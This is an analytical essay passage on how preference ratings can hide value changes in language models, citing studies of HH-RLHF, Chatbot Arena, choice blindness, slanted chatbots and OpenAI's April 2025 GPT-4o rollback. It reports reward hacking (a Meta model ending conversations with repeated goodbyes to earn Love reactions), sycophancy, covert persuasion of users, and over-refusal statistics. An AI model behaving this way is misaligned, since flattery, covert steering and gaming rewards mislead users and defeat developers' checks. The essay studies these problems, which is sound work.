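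*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) includes examples from HH-RLHF that show how much the ethical contrast between two answers can vary. In one conversation, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The preferred answer suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over something valuable, such as a wallet or phone. The rejected one suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. A rater who cares about the victim has no good option. In another conversation, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests breathing exercises or mindfulness, while the rejected one is glad that the user is enjoying the alcohol. This pair does offer a choice between values, and the rater chose the more responsible answer.

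Oprea and Bâra's statistics suggest that many of the differences between preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF are small. The preferred answer is only about three words longer on average. Their refusal detector flags 72 to 73% of both kinds, although a rate this high probably includes much more than outright refusals. Most answers of both kinds have toxicity scores near zero, but the rejected ones include more extreme cases.

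Adding a measure of toxicity to a reward model that had previously used only the text raised its score from 0.74 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No other single measure raised the score as much, which fits the evidence that raters reject toxic answers. But adding length raised it to 0.77 even though length barely differed between answers, so these gains are a poor guide to how much weight raters give each feature.

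### Training on a larger value gap

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether a larger difference in stance would change the models more. They had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained on these pairs twice, labelling the supportive answer as preferred in one run and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how far the probability of the preferred stance moved for a small Llama 3 model under three training methods. PPO is the algorithm commonly used in RLHF with a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO.

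| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, the preferred answers could move the model a long way in either direction, but PPO hardly moved it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for departing from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed more change.

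The size of the value gap is only part of the explanation. Training with SimPO on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs produced the 0.27 rise in support for climate action mentioned earlier, slightly more than the 0.24 from pairs designed to favour support. PPO also produced a larger rise with the ordinary pairs, 0.20 compared with 0.05. The experiment shows that a larger gap can have a large effect under DPO, but it doesn't show that a small gap keeps a model's values stable under every method.

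### Little weight or little contrast

In the formula used for the hidden debt, values contribute *b*v·Δv to the difference in scores. This product can be close to zero because raters give the value little weight or because the two answers hardly differ on it. A developer who looks only at the choices can't tell which, as two invented cases show:

| Invented case | Weight on the value | Value gap in the data | More considerate answer wins | New version wins when values clearly differ |
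|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters care, but the answers are similar | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50.5% | 45% |
| Raters barely care, and the answers differ | 0.02 | 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

The more considerate answer wins 50.5% of the time in both datasets. The last column shows the result if the developer later tests a new version with the same style as the old one but much less regard for the value (Δv = −1). Raters who care about the value would vote against the new version, while raters who barely care would rate the two almost equally.

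When the answers are too similar, the developer needs pairs that differ more in values. Collecting more pairs like the existing ones is very inefficient, because with a gap of 0.1, the test described earlier would need about 78,400 comparisons to detect the raters' concern, instead of 784 with a gap of 1. When raters give the value little weight, clearer contrasts won't help much. The developer may need to ask a different question, find raters who have reason to care, or settle the matter with a written policy instead of a vote.

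HH-RLHF looks more like a case of low contrast between the answers being compared. Its raters penalise harmful answers when a pair includes one, but most pairs on public controversies hardly differ in stance. This diagnosis is only partial, because rejecting help with violence doesn't show how much the same raters care about, say, fairness to immigrants.

Movva and colleagues draw a similar distinction between measurable preferences, on which a dataset's answers differ, and expressed preferences, which predict people's choices. They compare two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from many models and differ mainly in tone, style and whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four answers with "diverse values", and these differ more in what they recommend. So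 the way developers generate answers affects which values raters can judge.

Even when two answers differ in the value they express, raters may not be judging that value. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that raters probably disliked irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of sustainability. Another wanted to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid sustainability where it matters.

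### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena users respond strongly to refusals, where the answers clearly differ. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 points. In PRISM, the weight on cautious phrases was near zero, but this may only reflect a crude count of those phrases.

Movva and colleagues found that in pairs with especially high values on the refusal feature, users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer, often one with toxic or sexual content. Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions also lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. This effect didn't change when the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain it, and some users apparently wanted the content.

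To test how these votes affect a reward model, the researchers then trained one on Chatbot Arena data and gave it the safety questions from RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It chose correctly only 8.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and retrained the model, its accuracy rose to 46.2%, still less than half, with no loss in other areas such as mathematics. The test measures which answers a reward model prefers, so it doesn't directly show how a chatbot trained with that reward model would behave.

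Reversing the same labels also changed the ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Against an evenly matched opponent, a gain of 112 points raises the expected win rate from 50% to about 66%. A chatbot's willingness to refuse can therefore considerably affect its ranking.

### Ethical error or fair objection?

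Not every vote against a refusal is a moral failure. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and separated refusals on ethical grounds from those where the model lacked the ability or information to answer.

| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 13% |
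| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than half the time because many comparisons end in ties. Technical refusals do badly, so part of the penalty for refusing is probably for leaving the user without an answer. Ethical refusals do even worse, but their penalty is smaller when the request is clearly sensitive, for example because it involves illegal content, as one would expect if some voters were objecting to needless caution.

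The same objection is plausible for some of the cases that Movva and colleagues label unsafe. One of their four printed examples is a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Many readers would consider this ordinary fiction. Another asks for a script that dwells on the body of a young cartoon character, and refusing that request is much easier to defend. Reversing both labels replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers', which may be right for the script but wrong for the interview.

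Models also refuse requests with public value. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found in tests that models sometimes refused to write flyers and poems critical of governments. Users who vote against such refusals can reasonably claim to be defending free expression.

Some voters may accept a refusal but dislike how the model expresses it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical, and that refusals typically criticised the request and did little to soften the message. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* found that people were more satisfied with occasional refusals when the model explained them, but still less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. That preference is hard to defend as a judgment of quality unless people didn't notice that the answers were made up.

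*Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, tested alternatives to a flat refusal with 480 participants and 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while whether the user meant harm explained only 0.04%. If voters on Chatbot Arena judge similarly, their votes are weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong.

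User behaviour outside voting sites is just as hard to interpret. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Users may leave because they feel insulted or because they have nothing more to ask, and neither reason shows whether the model should have helped.

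To decide whether a vote was mistaken, a developer has to judge the request separately, including its effects on people who have no vote. Helping a user deceive someone benefits the user at the other person's expense. When asked about the hidden debt, the old version refuses to help hide it but offers to help write a repayment plan. The research on partial compliance suggests that raters would mind this less than a flat refusal, though they might still prefer the version that does what the user asked.

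## Whether people notice that values have changed

A rater can pick the version with worse values and still notice what is wrong with it. Someone who prefers the new version's help with the hidden debt might mention in a comment that it no longer considers the husband. A developer who reads the comment learns about the value change even if the win rate doesn't show it. The change stays hidden only if people don't notice it or don't mention it.

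### Swapping an answer after the choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026; not the Wu who worked with Aji) tested how well annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF and picked the better answer in each pair. After ten of these choices, Wu showed the worker the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked for a written reason. On four of the ten pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

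The method comes from research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped what they chose for something else. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu's annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. An annotator chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. The annotator praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information". But most of the written reasons were not such clear defences of a rejected answer:

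| What the written reason referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 9% |
| The answer the annotator had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page, which the annotator had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

The 91% therefore overstates how many annotators adopted the wrong answer as their own. More than a third of the reasons fitted the original choice, so these annotators either remembered it or wrote their reason without reading the page closely. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because a developer who collects only choices doesn't learn about doubts that annotators keep to themselves.

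The result is more encouraging for a developer who also collects objections. Eleven of the 50 annotators objected at least once, and 18 complaints about the same fault would be hard to miss. However, "this isn't what I chose" is a specific complaint about an obvious error. Annotators are less likely to think to report that a model seems to care less about people outside the conversation.

The experiment is also limited as a guide to value changes because the sample was small and Wu swapped two answers to one prompt, not successive versions of a model. Annotators couldn't see both answers after the swap, although professional annotation platforms often keep both on the screen. The experiment was therefore less like a pairwise comparison and more like using a chatbot after an update, when users can compare the new version only with their memory of the old one. But a regular user may remember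 months of conversations, while Wu's annotators had read each answer once.

Many of the swaps may also have changed little that the annotators cared about. Wu excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording, and most HH-RLHF pairs on public controversies hardly differ in stance. The annotators agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many choices were close. People seem to notice more switches when their own moral views are involved. In earlier research that Wu describes, participants detected 33 to 50% of such switches at the time.

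### Wrong labels that barely lower accuracy

Wu also tested whether a developer would notice if some of the preference labels in a dataset were wrong. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

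These figures understate how much the reward models had changed. In a small model, the average gap between scores for preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong. In a larger model, it halved at 33%. The small model also relied more on length as the labels became less informative about what people preferred. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed.

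The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the models lost almost all of the useful signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact. Annotators probably also find close choices the hardest to keep track of.

The two experiments don't connect directly, though. Wu swapped the answers after the annotators had chosen, so the swaps didn't corrupt any labels, and the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Random reversals also differ from a bias that most raters share. If raters consistently reward a warm answer that ignores other people's interests, the labels in a developer's test set will contain the same bias as the training labels, and accuracy might not fall at all.

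### Chatbots with shifted values

Several research groups have given a chatbot a moral or political slant and measured its effect on people. Most were studying persuasion, so their evidence on whether people noticed the slant is often indirect.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment. It argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. For the other four cases, participants talked with a control chatbot about non-moral topics.

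Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, in a smaller group of 26. Ratings in the control condition hardly changed. Ratings far from the midpoint tend to drift back towards it anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

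Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but the ratings don't show this. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had taken a side, and a person can like a debate opponent and find their arguments convincing while knowing what the opponent wants. The control conversation also wasn't about morality, so participants couldn't compare a slanted discussion of a case with a balanced one.

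The ratings show that satisfaction questions can fail to reveal a chatbot's moral slant. A developer who asked users only whether they liked the chatbot and found it convincing would have had no reason to investigate further.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending, one for higher spending, and one stayed neutral. The researchers told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. On an eight-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for higher spending and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, a significant difference. It fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for lower spending, but this didn't differ significantly from the neutral result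 (*p* = 0.41). The study is therefore weaker evidence of influence than its abstract suggests. It also can't isolate the effect of values, because the researchers told the persuasive chatbots to argue for a conclusion as well as to frame it in terms of fiscal conservatism.

Wise and colleagues didn't measure whether people noticed the framing. Some people clearly noticed the chatbot's position, since 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that favored higher spending argued with it and kept their original view. But open resistance doesn't reliably show that people have detected a slant, because some conservatives were just as combative with the neutral chatbot, and a few resorted to name-calling.

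Noticing a slant may not protect people from it. In an experiment reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without being told which. In one task, they acted as a mayor dividing a budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans' services. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced no less than those who didn't, but this is only a correlation because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who recognised it.

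In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions to help participants think and not to recommend anything or advocate any value.

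After the conversations, participants gave more importance to personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to social ones. On a scale built from six-point ratings, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the group that read the text. It had mostly disappeared by the next task. Participants' ratings of the models, including quality, intelligence and moral trust, didn't reliably predict whose values shifted.

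Ratings also didn't differ significantly between the three models, but this is weak evidence about whether people notice a difference in values, because the researchers hadn't given the models different values and all three moved people in much the same direction. Rahman and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with writing assistants that favoured one side of a debate. Most participants were unaware of the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it.

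### Eight weeks with a changed chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested people under conditions closer to those of a real update. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the main experiment. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

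The table gives the differences from participants who had no persuasive conversations, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Chatbot seems biased | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Chatbot is trying to persuade | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden persuasion had little effect on political views, but some people noticed it. Perceived bias rose by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, a small increase but about three and a half times as large as the change in views. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the changed chatbot would give a higher bias rating than a random user of the unmodified one about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the openly persuasive conversation, the figure is about 82%.

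The equal ratings in Teng and colleagues' experiment don't rule out a small difference. A comparison with 53 people has a good chance of finding a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.12. Velez and colleagues used a much larger sample, 2,052 people, to estimate perceived bias.

The difference was small partly because the changed behaviour was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. The same dilution that affects how people vote also affects what they notice. If only those who encountered the arguments saw more bias, the difference among them would be roughly twice as large.

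Trust in the platform and the number of messages people sent were about the same in both groups, but users of the changed chatbot were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tracked only trust and usage would have seen nothing wrong, but it might have seen a small warning if it had also asked users about bias or future use.

In some ways these participants were well placed to notice. The chatbot argued against their views, which probably stands out more than a slant they share, since people in earlier experiments tended to see chatbots that validated their views as unbiased. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. But the researchers had designed the arguments to be unobtrusive, whereas a model whose values have changed has no instructions to argue unobtrusively.

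The researchers changed the chatbot's position without deliberately changing its style. If they had also made it warmer and added headings, the obvious difference might have made people more suspicious, or people might have attributed everything that felt different to the new style. The trial can't show which is more likely. It also tested a position on one policy, which is narrower than a change in what a model treats as important.

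### Asking about named values

People may notice more if someone tells them what to look for. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this while checking an automated measure of values. They used a standard set of 19 values from psychology, including achievement, security and concern for others. For each dilemma, they selected the two relevant values that mattered most to a user and told a model to emphasise them. They could also tell it to give less weight to relevant values that the user cared about less.

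Fifty-one people each read ten answers, five the model wrote with these instructions and five it wrote without them. They rated how strongly each answer expressed six named values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Only three of the six values were relevant to the dilemma.

| Values that people rated | Ordinary answers | Answers with value instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The two values the model was told to emphasise | 4.44 | 4.62 |
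| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Ratings rose for the values the researchers had targeted and stayed almost the same for the others. A general liking for one set of answers, or halo effect, is an unlikely explanation because it would probably have raised all the ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also changed the model with instructions rather than further training to reduce the chance that readers would respond to differences in style. However, they didn't match the answers for length or tone.

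The difference was small and only just significant (*p* = 0.031), even with 510 ratings of whole answers. A reviewer who reads a handful of answers from each version couldn't reliably spot it. The difference may have been small partly because the ordinary answers already expressed the targeted values fairly strongly, which left limited room for an increase. Readers also gave irrelevant values an average of 3.23, so they seem to have found some trace of almost any value when asked about it. They were much better at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant values (a gap of 1.2 points) than at detecting the change in the model's emphasis.

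### Noticing unprompted and judging on request

The studies differ in how much help they gave people. Wu's annotators had to notice a swap and object to it without being asked. Velez and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot seemed biased but didn't tell them what the bias might be about, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh named the values.

The numbers can't establish that detection improves with each step. The difference was about 3% of the scale's length for perceived bias and about 4% for named values. The changes were also very different. Every steered answer in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study was written under instructions to emphasise certain values, while many of Velez and colleagues' participants never encountered the changed behaviour. Nobody has asked these different kinds of question about the same pair of models.

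Naming the value has a clearer advantage because the answers show what has changed. A higher bias rating is a sign that something may be wrong. Higher ratings for two particular values, with no change in the others, also show the developer where to look. But the developer has to include the right values in the questionnaire, which is difficult when nobody suspects a change. Asking about all 19 values would reduce that problem but require many more ratings per answer and produce more false alarms.

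Named questions could be especially useful for omissions. People in Park and colleagues' experiment often didn't notice that an argument was missing an important step, and a reader of the new hidden-debt answer could similarly fail to notice that it leaves out the husband. A question such as "How much does this answer consider the husband's interests?" makes the omission easier to see because the reader has to look for those interests in the answer. This is an inference, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested changes in emphasis, not omissions.

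Separate questions about accuracy didn't significantly help Wu and Aji's crowd workers, but checking accuracy often means looking something up. Readers can judge from the text alone how much an answer emphasises security or concern for others. This can still be difficult, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite research in which even trained annotators agreed only moderately about the values a text expresses.

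Skilled reviewers may sometimes notice a change even when no specific value has been named. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published experiment in which people compare two versions of a model that have different values but the same style. The most direct way to test whether style hides a change in values would be to add a second condition in which the style changes too, and see whether people notice the change in values less often.

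In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the closest study, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained two models to follow different constitutions, which are written lists of principles for a model's behaviour. One was Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For the other, 1,002 US adults proposed principles and voted on them, and the researchers kept those with broad support across opinion groups.

Afterwards, the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model on a standard test covering nine dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. Yet people who compared the two found them about equally helpful and harmless.

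The tie between models with different principles doesn't show that people failed to notice a difference in values. The raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and two models can be equally helpful while following different principles. The tie could also reflect dilution or a small overall difference. The researchers didn't control for style, so they couldn't tell whether style had hidden a difference.

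Real model updates could be used for a better test. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that the values of the model Mistral Small changed sharply between two versions released a few months apart. Its score for benevolence, or concern for people close to oneself, rose from −0.22 to 0.92. Three versions of GPT-4o differed very little. These scores come from testing the models directly, so they don't show whether users noticed the changes. Having people compare the two Mistral versions side by side wouldn't show this either, because the style may have changed too.

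*EVALUESTEER* (2025) offers a way to study changes in values separately from changes in style. Its answers combine chosen values with chosen styles, such as concise or verbose writing, and its quality checks score the two separately. A researcher could use such answers to show people a change in values with the style held constant, then the same change with a new style. So far, the benchmark has tested reward models, not human readers.

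## How style-driven ratings affect training and release decisions

A developer who misses a value change in one version of a model may build the next version on it and train that next version on the same kind of ratings.

### From ratings to the next release

Suppose raters prefer warm answers. A reward model trained on their choices scores warm answers higher, and training with that reward model makes the language model's answers warmer. Raters with the same taste then approve the new version, and their choices between its answers can become preference data for the next round of training.

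Training can magnify a modest preference. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 10% of answers open warmly, the model writes four per prompt, and the reward model always prefers a warm one. The chance that at least one of the four is warm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the model learns to match the selected answers, 34% of its answers will then open warmly, and a second round will raise this to 81%. The shift is slower in real training because reward models respond to many features at once and developers usually penalise departures from the starting model.

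Training that changes a model's style can also change its values. If the warm answers in the preference data also tend to take the user's side against other people, training may increase both tendencies. Developers also tend to compare each version with the one before it, so small losses in value can add up. Suppose five successive updates each make the change in the hidden-debt example, with a style term of +0.4 and a value term of −0.2. Each version would win 55% of comparisons with the previous one. By the fifth update, the value term relative to the original model would be −1.0, so if the fifth version wrote in the original's style, it would win only 27% of comparisons with the original.

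A model's own answers can also carry a habit into later training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with these words above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Many answers that mentioned the creatures were then used to train GPT-5.5, which had the same habit even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

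OpenAI doesn't attribute the goblins to human ratings, and a fondness for goblins barely counts as a value change. But if a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others, a model rewarded for agreeing warmly in casual chat might also agree more when users ask for moral advice.

### Training on Love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model using user reactions, then tested it on real users. Users of Meta's chatbot can give an answer a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

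P[Love] is a reward model trained on a million answers to predict which would receive a heart. Three versions of a Llama 3 model were then trained using P[Love] together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from expert annotators. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the P[Love] weight varied. An A/B test then compared the versions on at least a million prompts each.

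| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%.

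The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers can't explain the extra hearts.

The aggressive version also showed reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward). Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began ending conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the moderate version, but it too asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

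The paper's introduction describes the trained models as maintaining helpfulness and safety, but in its results helpfulness fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and both had slightly more safety violations. The safety differences are hard to interpret because the published figures have no margins of error. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, which may have learned its annotators' style preferences.

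None of these measures shows whether the model began to endorse users more. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and answers to relationship questions in particular can please the user at someone else's expense. The experiment is good evidence that training on reactions changes tone and can reduce quality, but it doesn't show whether the model's values changed.

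Han and colleagues also suggest using P[Love] to decide on releases. Across ten earlier models that hadn't been trained on it, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions during A/B tests. They recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone. Those checks seem necessary, since P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. If a developer both trains and checks a model with P[Love], the check can't detect problems that P[Love] doesn't measure.

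### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users as a new reward signal, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. These are differences in substance, and because they appeared across many conversations, they amount to a value change.

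OpenAI's account describes four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | The results generally looked good, but no test used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | They focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide |
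| A/B test | The small group of users who tried the version seemed to like it |

The company chose the good numbers over the testers' impressions and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on the *New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidates, and that one known as HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss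 sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

### How well the case fits masking

The testers noticed that something had changed, but in OpenAI's account some of them paid more attention to how the model sounded than to what it was endorsing. This is the part of the case that best fits the idea that style hides value changes. The newspaper's account weakens this interpretation. If staff had already identified sycophancy, style didn't hide the change from them, and the company gave their judgment less weight than the A/B results.

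The lack of a sycophancy test in OpenAI's offline evaluations has little to do with style, because those evaluations could have missed the change even if the new version had sounded exactly like the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The A/B result could mean that users liked the friendlier tone enough to overlook the sycophancy, which would be masking by offset, or that they liked being told they were right, as participants did in the experiments on endorsement.

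Users complained right away about unearned flattery, which also counts against masking. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The complaints don't contradict the A/B test, since a new version wins 60% of the votes if 60 of 100 users slightly prefer it and 40 strongly dislike it. Among hundreds of millions of users, even a small minority can produce many complaints.

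The version that OpenAI restored may be a better example of a change that went unnoticed. It dated from late March, about a month before the rollback, and chief executive Sam Altman later described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Returning to the March version let OpenAI keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Those gains could have offset the sycophancy in users' ratings, though nobody has shown that they did. OpenAI did have some warning in March, when users emailed its leaders about strange and intense conversations with ChatGPT.

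### OpenAI's practice since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions of these problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and fuller notes on what each update changes.

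OpenAI's later measurements suggest progress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic answers in under 6% of targeted tests, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In early data from real use, the rate fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report on the company's figures. The wider trend may be less encouraging. Gubailovsky's Russian-language *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that Stanford researchers found language models became more likely to agree with users as they developed.

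Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because the product is useful. A company with that target still has a reason to favour whatever makes users come back.

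In a more recent release, OpenAI let results from real users outweigh a significant warning from an offline test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT's main models, shows that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the new model anyway, partly because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This is a better reason than the one in April 2025, since the company was looking for harmful answers instead of asking whether people liked the model. The report also covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no separate section on sycophancy, which doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped that test.

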